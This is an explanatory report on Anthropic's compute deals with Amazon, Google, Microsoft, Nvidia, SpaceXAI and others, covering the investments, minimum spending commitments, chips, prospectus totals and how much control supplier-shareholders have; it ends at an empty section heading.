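# Anthropic's compute partnerships with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, 2023 to 2026

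## Amazon and Google: investment, cloud contracts and custom chips, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of language models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in January 2021. Its most important input is computing power, and it trains Claude and runs it for customers on chips that belong mostly to other companies. Amazon and Google were the first large suppliers, and Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia joined them in late 2025. All four have also invested in Anthropic, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it by developing their own AI models. The first cloud contracts, in 2023, were worth a few billion dollars. By April 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon alone.

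### Why Anthropic needs compute, and why it rented

Compute is the processing capacity that an AI company uses to train and run its models. During training, computers process an enormous body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, of which there may be trillions, until the model predicts that text well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, so its cost rises with use. Research and training still take the larger share of Anthropic's compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports, from the company's prospectus, that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

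AI developers want more compute because training a model with more of it usually improves the model, a pattern they have relied on for years. An unnamed cloud company wrote in a document it gave to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft partnerships, cites both that remark and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In April 2024 Amodei put the cost of training a current model at close to $1 billion, and expected it to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

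Anthropic could not have built the necessary data centers itself in 2023. It had raised little more than $1 billion in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023). Microsoft, by comparison, had $19 billion in capital spending in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. A data center also needs land, permits, cooling, fast networks and a large power supply, all of which the cloud companies already had. Time was another constraint, since AI developers were reporting waits of several months even to rent chips. Anthropic continued renting for years. Its October 2026 prospectus included plans for data centers of its own, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

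Companies usually give the size of an AI data center in gigawatts (billions of watts), which measure how much electricity the site can draw at any moment. DataCenterNews compared the 2.2 gigawatts planned for one Amazon campus in Indiana with the demand of about 1.6 million homes, or roughly 730,000 homes per gigawatt. Gigawatts are convenient because they apply to chips of every make, but they only loosely indicate compute, since newer chips do more calculations per watt.

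Three kinds of chip recur in Anthropic's contracts. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia, the main maker, sells GPUs to cloud companies and other buyers, who also use them for graphics and scientific simulation. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), developed with the chip company Broadcom, is designed more specifically for AI. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium, and Amazon also has a related chip, Inferentia, for inference. As of January 2025, customers could only rent TPUs and Trainium chips, through Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, respectively.

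### The investments

Google partnered with Anthropic before Amazon did. On February 3, 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had chosen it as "preferred cloud provider" and that it intended to build large TPU and GPU clusters, which Anthropic planned to use for training. Anthropic published a shorter statement the same month. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, and press reports differ. According to Fortune (2023), the Financial Times reported $300 million for a stake of roughly 10 percent. The New York Times reported a valuation of roughly $5 billion, at which $300 million would be only 6 percent of the company. Bloomberg reported an investment of almost $400 million. By October, the Wall Street Journal was reporting $550 million, which may include later payments.

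On September 25, 2023, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. It paid $1.25 billion at the start. It completed the investment in March 2024 (Thurrott, *Amazon Expands Partnership with Anthropic*). On November 22, 2024, Anthropic announced a further $4 billion from Amazon, for a total of $8 billion.

In October 2023, about a month after Amazon's announcement, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal. FTC staff added this to Google's earlier $550 million for a total of $2.55 billion. Court filings in March 2025 provided better evidence. Citing them, DatacenterDynamics reported that Google had invested more than $3 billion and would invest another $750 million that September. Amazon's total, by contrast, comes from the companies' own announcements.

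### Whether the money was cloud credits

Unlike cash, cloud credits can be spent only on services from the cloud company that grants them. Anthropic could not have used Amazon credits to pay salaries or rent Google's TPUs.

Amazon seems to have invested cash rather than cloud credits. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) draws on an April 2026 company filing to describe Amazon's holding as a mix of nonvoting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, cites $8.0 billion of convertible notes from 2023 to 2025 in Amazon's quarterly report. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic mentioned credits when they announced the investments. The evidence that Google invested cash is weaker. The $750 million due in September 2025 was convertible debt,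 but reports from early 2023 did not separate money from computing resources.

Anthropic nevertheless had to spend much of the cash with its investors. It accepted minimum commitments, which are sums a buyer owes over the life of a contract whether or not it uses the capacity. According to press reports collected by FTC staff, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, as much as Amazon had promised to invest. Its commitment to Google was at least $3 billion. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and concluded that the cloud company was, to a significant extent, investing by providing computing.

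At least one of the cloud companies publicly disputed that its investment and cloud contract were connected, saying that separate teams had negotiated them. The internal documents suggest otherwise. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership. One also calculated that its risk was low, because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. FTC staff withheld the names in both cases, and the study also covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, so the remarks may not concern Anthropic.

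Cash with a spending commitment still differs from credits. Anthropic had the money within months, could use it for anything, and owed the cloud payments over several years. But it would have had to pay for AWS capacity it no longer wanted, while a company that leaves credits unspent loses only the credits.

### What "primary" means

In September 2023, Amazon described itself as Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads", including safety research and the development of future models. It said Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads on AWS. That plan is the closest thing to a definition of "primary cloud provider" that either company published. In November 2024, Amazon added the title "primary training partner" and said Anthropic would train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia. This title refers to building new models rather than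 to rented computing in general. The companies did not say what minimum share of training it required.

Neither Amazon nor Google was Anthropic's exclusive supplier in 2023. Anthropic's announcement of the Amazon deal, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* (2023), said the company would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions". Six weeks later, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) said Anthropic would run inference on Google's new TPU v5e chips. OpenAI, by contrast, had Microsoft as its "exclusive cloud provider" at the time.

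Titles such as "primary cloud provider" had commercial value in themselves. FTC staff listed Amazon's right to use that title under brand association, and noted that in at least one partnership the two sides had negotiated the terms of such branding. Google's title in February 2023 had been "preferred", which Meyer (2023), in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*, jokingly called "ancient news" by September. These titles are a poor guide to where Claude ran, and the number of chips in use is better evidence.

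### Trainium

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, makes Trainium almost entirely for neural network arithmetic, so it can leave out circuits that a general-purpose chip needs. Amazon has always promoted Trainium on price, arguing that customers get more training per dollar than they would with GPUs.

Trainium's drawback is its software. Programmers control Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a platform that works only on Nvidia chips and had about four million developers by 2023. Trainium's equivalent, Neuron, works only on Amazon's chips. A developer who moves a model from GPUs to Trainium has to rewrite the code that deals directly with the hardware, and in 2023 far fewer people knew how to write such code for Neuron than for CUDA.

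In November 2024 Anthropic said that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium, contributing to Neuron, and working closely with Annapurna's design team. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Software can generate kernels automatically, but a skilled engineer can often get more performance from the same chip by choosing when each block of numbers moves from memory to the arithmetic circuits, so that the circuits are rarely idle.

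Anthropic's engineers influenced the chips through feedback. A very large training run exposes weaknesses that a small test may miss, and Annapurna can correct them in the next generation. Amazon said in April 2026 that feedback from Claude's training was shaping its next chips, and that other AWS customers would benefit too. The extent of Anthropic's contribution is hard to judge, because the 2023 and 2024 announcements do not mention any specific Trainium feature that came from its engineers.

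Few developers will adopt a new chip with immature software, and the software matures only under heavy use. As a large customer, Anthropic provided that use, along with a well-known model that Amazon could point to when selling Trainium to others. The FTC documents, which again do not name the companies, show similar motives. One cloud company wanted to make sure that a major AI developer was not training solely on a competitor's chips, and a participant in one partnership estimated that joint design work had improved performance for the price. Amazon also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, and its customers got early access to a service for adapting new Claude models to their own data. By April 2026, more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock.

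### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS built for Anthropic. Amazon announced it in late 2024 and declared it fully operational in October 2025, with nearly half a million chips. Amazon said the cluster had more than five times the compute Anthropic had used to train its previous models, but did not say how it measured this.

The best-known site is a campus near New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, Indiana, which SiliconANGLE (2025) valued at $11 billion. Construction began in September 2024 on 1,200 acres of former farmland. Seven of the 30 buildings AWS plans were in use when the project opened. SiliconANGLE reported that those seven buildings held nearly 500,000 of the chips, but Amazon described the cluster as spread over several data centers in the United States. If the Indiana figure is right, and the 30 buildings share the planned 2.2 gigawatts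 equally, the first seven would draw about half a gigawatt, or roughly one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and networking.

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange partial results. If the connections are slow, expensive chips sit idle. AWS puts 16 Trainium2 chips in each server and joins four servers into a 64-chip "UltraServer" with very fast links called NeuronLink. A second network, Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects UltraServers within and between data centers. Rainier opened with half a million chips, enough for only about 7,800 UltraServers, so Amazon's statement that it consists of "tens of thousands" of them cannot be right for the opening.

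Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than one million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, counting both training and inference. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was using over one million. That figure covers all of Anthropic's Trainium2 use, so it may include chips outside Project Rainier.

### The agreement for up to one million TPUs

On October 23, 2025, shortly before Rainier opened, Anthropic announced an expansion of similar size with Google, in which it planned to use up to one million TPUs. Anthropic described the expansion as "worth tens of billions of dollars" and expected it to bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) had put the value in the high tens of billions, citing people familiar with the talks. Google Cloud (2025) said Anthropic had chosen TPUs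 for their price-performance and efficiency, and because its engineers already had experience with them. The agreement also included other Google Cloud services, so not all of the money was for chips.

"Up to one million" is a maximum, so the announcement would still be accurate if Anthropic took only 400,000 TPUs. The companies did not say how many chips Anthropic had to pay for, over how many years, or what either side would owe if Google delivered late or Anthropic needed less. They also did not say whether the tens of billions of dollars was a minimum commitment or the price of the full million. It is also unclear which generations of TPU the million would include. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, mentioned Ironwood, the seventh generation, as part of Google's range, but a million older chips would provide much less compute. Anthropic expected more than a gigawatt of capacity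 in 2026 but did not say when it would reach one million chips.

Such ceilings are sometimes reached, as when Amazon invested the full amount of its 2023 commitment of "up to $4 billion" within about six months. But supplying chips takes longer than transferring money, because the supplier has to manufacture them and find buildings and electricity for them. The gigawatt expected in 2026 was therefore a firmer indication of what Anthropic would get than the ceiling was.

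### Running one model on three kinds of chip

In the same announcement, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider" and described a strategy of using TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs together. Supporting all three takes a lot of engineering time. A company that uses only Nvidia GPUs can tune its kernels just for CUDA, but Anthropic also has to tune them for Amazon's Neuron and Google's TPU software, and repeat much of that work when a new generation of chips arrives or its researchers change the model's design. It also has to check that Claude behaves the same way on every chip, since chips can round numbers differently and small differences can add up. Even changing cloud providers is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still going on 17 months later.

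Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for using several kinds of chips despite the drawbacks: it can match each job to the most suitable chip, and problems on one platform affect customers less. Using several kinds also gives Anthropic access to more supply, which is very important when no single cloud company has enough chips to spare.

The effect on bargaining power is harder to establish. In principle, a customer that can already run its models on a rival's hardware can credibly threaten to place its next order there. In 2023, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more only weeks after Amazon became Anthropic's primary provider, which fits this account, but Google may have wanted a larger stake anyway. The prices Anthropic pays would settle the question, but they are not public. FTC staff found that some discounts in the partnerships were significantly larger than certain advertised ones,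 but could not compare them with those that other large customers negotiate privately.

There are also good reasons to think the advantage was limited. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that nearly everyone had less AI capacity than demand, and a seller in that position has little need to cut its prices. Anthropic's work on Trainium also limited it, because kernels written for Amazon's chips can't be used on other companies' chips. A press report quoted by FTC staff warned that Trainium could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds or lease its own data centers. The 2025 TPU agreement shows that Anthropic could still place a very large order elsewhere, but it owed AWS the billions it had already promised, whichever chips it preferred.

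## What Anthropic has committed to buy since November 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic's largest announced purchase was its TPU agreement with Google, worth tens of billions of dollars. By November 2, 2026, its purchase contracts and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total comes from an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had left the number blank in the version published on October 26.

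The total includes money Anthropic must pay even if it leaves the chips idle, and money it will owe only if a supplier finances and builds a data center. Press reports have often added these sums together, along with maximums that Anthropic may never reach.

### Ceilings, minimums, cancellable contracts and leases

An "up to" figure, such as the "up to one million" TPUs announced in October 2025, is the most that a buyer expects to take. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs from Nvidia's competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). The companies will start installing them in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). In a confidential draft of its prospectus, Anthropic expected the purchase to cost more than $20 billion, which is a better guide to its likely size than the 2-gigawatt ceiling.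 Reuters saw the draft, and KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries its report of September 29, 2026.

Under an April 2026 contract, Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion over ten years, no matter how little of Amazon's capacity it uses.

Anthropic may pay SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but after an initial period either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

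Anthropic has equipment leases with Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, worth about $161.2 billion according to the draft prospectus. Neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. Many of these leases probably have not begun, because Anthropic expected the TPUs it ordered in April 2026 to come online only from 2027. A lease begins when the owner hands over the building or equipment. Until then, the tenant normally pays no rent, and under US accounting rules the lease does not appear among its debts.

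### Microsoft and Nvidia

On November 18, 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It also announced plans for up to 1 gigawatt of additional capacity on Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion. According to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, part of that money arrived in February 2026 in a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

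Anthropic now owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to the public prospectus of October 26, about 50% more than the $30 billion announced. The minimum was $31.4 billion in the draft that Reuters saw. The payments run from November 2026, a year after the announcement, until mid-2033.

Anthropic can leave the contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. But Microsoft supplies the capacity in tranches, and Anthropic can cancel any that Microsoft has not delivered. That right may prove useful, because Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

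### Amazon, Google and Broadcom

Anthropic announced two larger purchases in April 2026. One was an April 6 agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, mostly in the United States (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the agreement its most significant compute commitment to date but did not give a price. A later funding announcement, published by the Singaporean state investor GIC, listed the capacity as five gigawatts.

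Two weeks later, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The commitment covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Anthropic can also buy later generations. Nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity was due to be online by the end of 2026, leaving at least four-fifths of the maximum for later years.

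The $100 billion probably won't pay for the full 5 gigawatts. Anthropic agreed to pay Volta Infra, a supplier in Norway, $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, according to Forkast, or about $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, the $110 billion minimum would buy an average of less than one gigawatt over the ten years of the Amazon contract. Amazon's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, and capacity will build up gradually, but neither seems enough to explain a gap that large. If Anthropic takes anything close to five gigawatts, it will probably pay Amazon much more than the minimum.

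The TPU purchases are spread over several contracts. Anthropic owes Google a minimum amount under a hosting agreement signed in March 2026 and amended through October, and it rents equipment from Broadcom. It has also committed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates that this additional capacity will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much the suppliers deliver and how they deploy it.

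### What Anthropic owes the three cloud companies

The terms below are those of the November 2 amendment. The yearly averages are Sean's, and assume equal payments throughout each contract.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Yearly average | If Anthropic uses less | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | It pays the difference (true-up) | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
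| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | It pays the difference (true-up) | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May or June 2033 | $6.7 billion | It still owes the minimum | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to remedy; it can also cancel undelivered tranches |

Sean says the Microsoft contract ends in June 2033, while Reuters and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, say May 2033. The one-month difference barely changes the average.

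A true-up is a payment that makes up the difference when a customer spends less than its minimum. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would owe the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions, even if demand for Claude had fallen. The cloud companies also bear risks, because they have to build the capacity before they can collect the money and, as Zinner points out, a right to payment does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money when it is due.

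The three minimums total $276.2 billion, or 31 percent of the $895.4 billion. They average roughly $34 billion a year while all three contracts are running. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year, so the minimums alone would make up most of a year's spending at that rate. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as the suppliers deliver more capacity.

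Anthropic's minimum purchase commitment to Google also rose, from $111.1 billion in the confidential draft to $114.5 billion on October 26 and $121.3 billion a week later. One reason to accept such terms is that compute costs less under longer contracts. Anthropic said the $5.0 billion of compute it used under short-term commitments in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It listed this higher cost first among the causes of its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

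### SpaceXAI and smaller suppliers

The SpaceXAI contracts give Anthropic access to Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and that either side could leave at 90 days' notice. The maximum total rose to $84.5 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus and $120.5 billion in the October version, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

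The exit terms became stricter as the contracts grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the terms SpaceX described in June, either side could have left by early November 2026. Under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, neither side can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest exits are in April and at the end of May 2027.

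Even so, most of the $120.5 billion is optional. Seven months at the full rate, from November 2026 through May 2027, would cost $21.7 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum. Anthropic must pay less than that for those months, because SpaceXAI was still adding capacity in November and one agreement could end in April. But SpaceX can end the agreements on the same terms, so this capacity is less secure than Amazon's or Google's. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

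Anthropic has also signed with several smaller suppliers. The largest of these contracts may be a $45 billion deal with Nscale, which is developing a 1.35-gigawatt campus in West Virginia. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* reports that Microsoft had earlier walked away from a letter of intent for the same site. According to figures in Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026), Anthropic's data center capacity would grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028.

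### Why the published totals differ

Totals published in the autumn of 2026 range from less than $500 billion to about $900 billion, partly because the commitments were growing and partly because the totals include different things.

The $518 billion that Reuters reported from the confidential draft combines the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the Broadcom leases, the maximum for SpaceXAI and the expected cost of the AMD capacity. Anthropic described about 80 percent of the total as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of the three minimums and the Broadcom leases. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives almost the same total, possibly by coincidence.

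On October 26, the day the prospectus became public, Fortune published two totals. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion of deals with various providers and the $125 billion to $150 billion of later TPU purchases. The article dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun.

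Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The $475 billion includes "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. That figure equals the October filing's minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft plus $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. "At least" is therefore wrong for the SpaceXAI amount, which is nearly a third of the $389.9 billion.

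The $895.4 billion figure is the broadest of these counts because it covers both purchase commitments and leases, including contracts Anthropic signed in October. Anthropic raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In the November 2 version, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

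Anthropic may not have to pay the full $895.4 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it, almost a quarter, belongs to agreements that a party can already terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. The remaining $682 billion or so is on firmer terms.

Anthropic also excluded from the total an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments under agreements without a fixed value. These appear to include the TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031. Adding the excluded payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

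It is unclear how Anthropic counted its payments to SpaceXAI. At the full rate, payments after the earliest exit dates would come to at least $12 billion by September 2027, but only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in that period is due under agreements that are conditional or can be terminated. Anthropic may have left the later SpaceXAI payments out of the total, or it may have treated them as firm because neither side could give notice yet.

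### Anthropic's own data centers

On November 12, 2025, Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in data centers with Fluidstack, a UK-based company, starting in Texas and New York. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described it as the first major data center project Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud companies. The sites were to open throughout 2026.

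In its prospectus, Anthropic uses the name Anthropic Direct for this approach, in which it leases chips and places them in dedicated data centers that other companies run for it. The first such facility opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic named a Fluidstack company as a provider of development and operations services, so the facility is probably one of the sites Anthropic announced in 2025.

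These data centers are Anthropic's own in that it is the only user and can shape the design, but other companies own most of what is in them. Lockwood says that a third party develops the land and puts up the building at the Fluidstack sites, and believes that Fluidstack then installs and operates the chips and networks. Google has agreed to cover the rent if Fluidstack cannot pay it. Much of the money for chips comes from separate companies that borrow to buy them and lease them to Anthropic. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a $35 billion loan, backed by Google, for leasing chips at five data centers. Anthropic undertook the project partly to depend less on the cloud companies, but it still relies on Google to back the financing.

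In August 2026 Anthropic arranged a similar division of roles with Theseus Infrastructure, a new company that will develop data centers and lease them to it. Funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management own Theseus together with GIC, and they will provide most of the equity for each project, according to Macquarie (2026). The partners did not disclose the sites, the sums involved or the capacity in gigawatts.

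Anthropic's partners also arrange the electricity, but Anthropic takes on much of the cost and risk. Some of its power and data center contracts have initial terms of 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Some planned sites will generate electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no upper limit on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power contract. The Broadcom equipment leases run for five years, so a 20-year power contract would outlast several generations of chips. Anthropic says its strategy is to secure buildings early and defer the larger spending on chips. This lets it choose newer chips later, but it may have to pay for a site long after it stops needing the chips it first planned to put there.

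Anthropic's accounts show that it buys little outright. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, less than 1 percent of the $50 billion it had announced with Fluidstack. At the end of June it had about $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases start between 2026 and 2028.

One figure covers six months of spending and the other many years of future rent, so they are not directly comparable. But even spread evenly over 20 years, the rent would come to about $16 billion a year, while Anthropic bought property and equipment at a rate of about $1 billion a year. Anthropic expects capital spending to make up a growing share of its infrastructure investment, along with leases and other commitments.

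## Whether suppliers who own shares can control Anthropic

Several of the companies that Anthropic owes these sums also own its shares, and some sell rival AI models. They could influence Anthropic in three ways. The first is formal control, through votes at shareholder meetings and seats on the board. The second is an economic stake, which is a share of the company's value, with or without votes. The third is leverage, which is the power to delay, reprice or withhold something the company needs.

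Amazon and Google have almost no formal control over Anthropic, but they have large economic stakes and considerable leverage. Microsoft and Nvidia own much less of the company. Broadcom's leverage comes from leasing chips to Anthropic and financing part of the rent.

### Votes and board seats

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes Class N shares, which are held mainly by strategic business partners. They have the same economic rights as the Class A shares on sale to the public, but no vote unless the law requires one. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among the holders. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A shares, and the buyer could vote.

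Even someone who bought every Class A share could not outvote the founders. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders would then decide these matters, but Amazon and Google still could not vote their Class N shares.

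The suppliers do not choose Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the founders' 50.1 percent decides who fills the other seats. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

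Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google, the two largest investors among its suppliers, also cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent. Each company can waive its own cap, so Anthropic cannot rely on the caps to keep the stakes small. But a company that exceeded its cap would get more non-voting shares and no more power over the board.

None of this gives the trustees or founders power over a supply contract. The trustees can replace directors who agreed to bad terms, but Anthropic is still bound by the contract. No shareholder vote can cancel a minimum payment or make Google deliver TPUs sooner.

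### How much the suppliers own

Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in June 2026, according to court documents that Nolan cites. Amazon's stake is harder to measure because much of it is in convertible notes. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Adding it Up* that Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and its preferred stock at $92.5 billion on September 30, 2026. At the share prices used for those values, the two holdings equal about 3.5 billion common shares. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by a charitable fund whose 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so Amazon's economic interest is around a fifth. That interest can exceed the 12 percent cap because the cap applies to shares, and the notes have not yet been converted.

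Microsoft and Nvidia have much smaller stakes. If they invested their full $5 billion and $10 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, Microsoft received about 1.3 percent and Nvidia about 2.6 percent. Later funding rounds will have diluted both stakes.

As Cape Fear Advisors point out, Anthropic's prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by their voting shares, so the company's largest supplier-investors, Amazon and Google, fall outside the sections where readers would normally look for them.

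### Financing from suppliers

Google, Amazon and Broadcom have agreed to provide further financing. The terms in the table come from Zinner for Google and Amazon, and from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, for Broadcom.

| Supplier | Invested under its 2026 agreement | Further financing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Up to $20 billion, on request until December 2030 | Revenue targets, and conditions under certain third-party compute agreements |
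| Amazon | $5.0 billion | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for compute capacity |
| Broadcom | – | Up to $42 billion of notes | Only for rent on Broadcom's chips |

Nolan and Rijo both put Google's conditional funding at $30 billion, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Anthropic had drawn none of it by June 30. The financing shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.

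Google's conditions would matter most if Anthropic's revenue fell, because Google could then defer its investment just when Anthropic would find its minimum payments hardest to meet. Anthropic says it has exceeded every revenue target so far, but it blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how close it has come to missing one. The capacity milestones in the Amazon agreement are also secret. Amazon probably has some influence over when Anthropic reaches them, since Amazon builds much of the capacity.

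Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, listed in its accounts as convertible notes. They have not yet become shares because that would have taken Amazon over its 12 percent cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money through a set-off, subtracting it from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $8 billion, it could pay $1.8 billion and treat the loans as repaid. This protects Amazon if Anthropic runs short of cash. For now, Amazon has little reason to use the set-off, because the shares it could get for the loans are worth more than 20 times the amount lent.

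An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees for leased equipment, and it can issue notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash. The notes usually carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so at 9 percent, a dollar of rent would grow to about $1.56 over five years. Like cloud credits, the notes can pay only for what the supplier sells, but Anthropic must repay them with interest.

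### Circular financing

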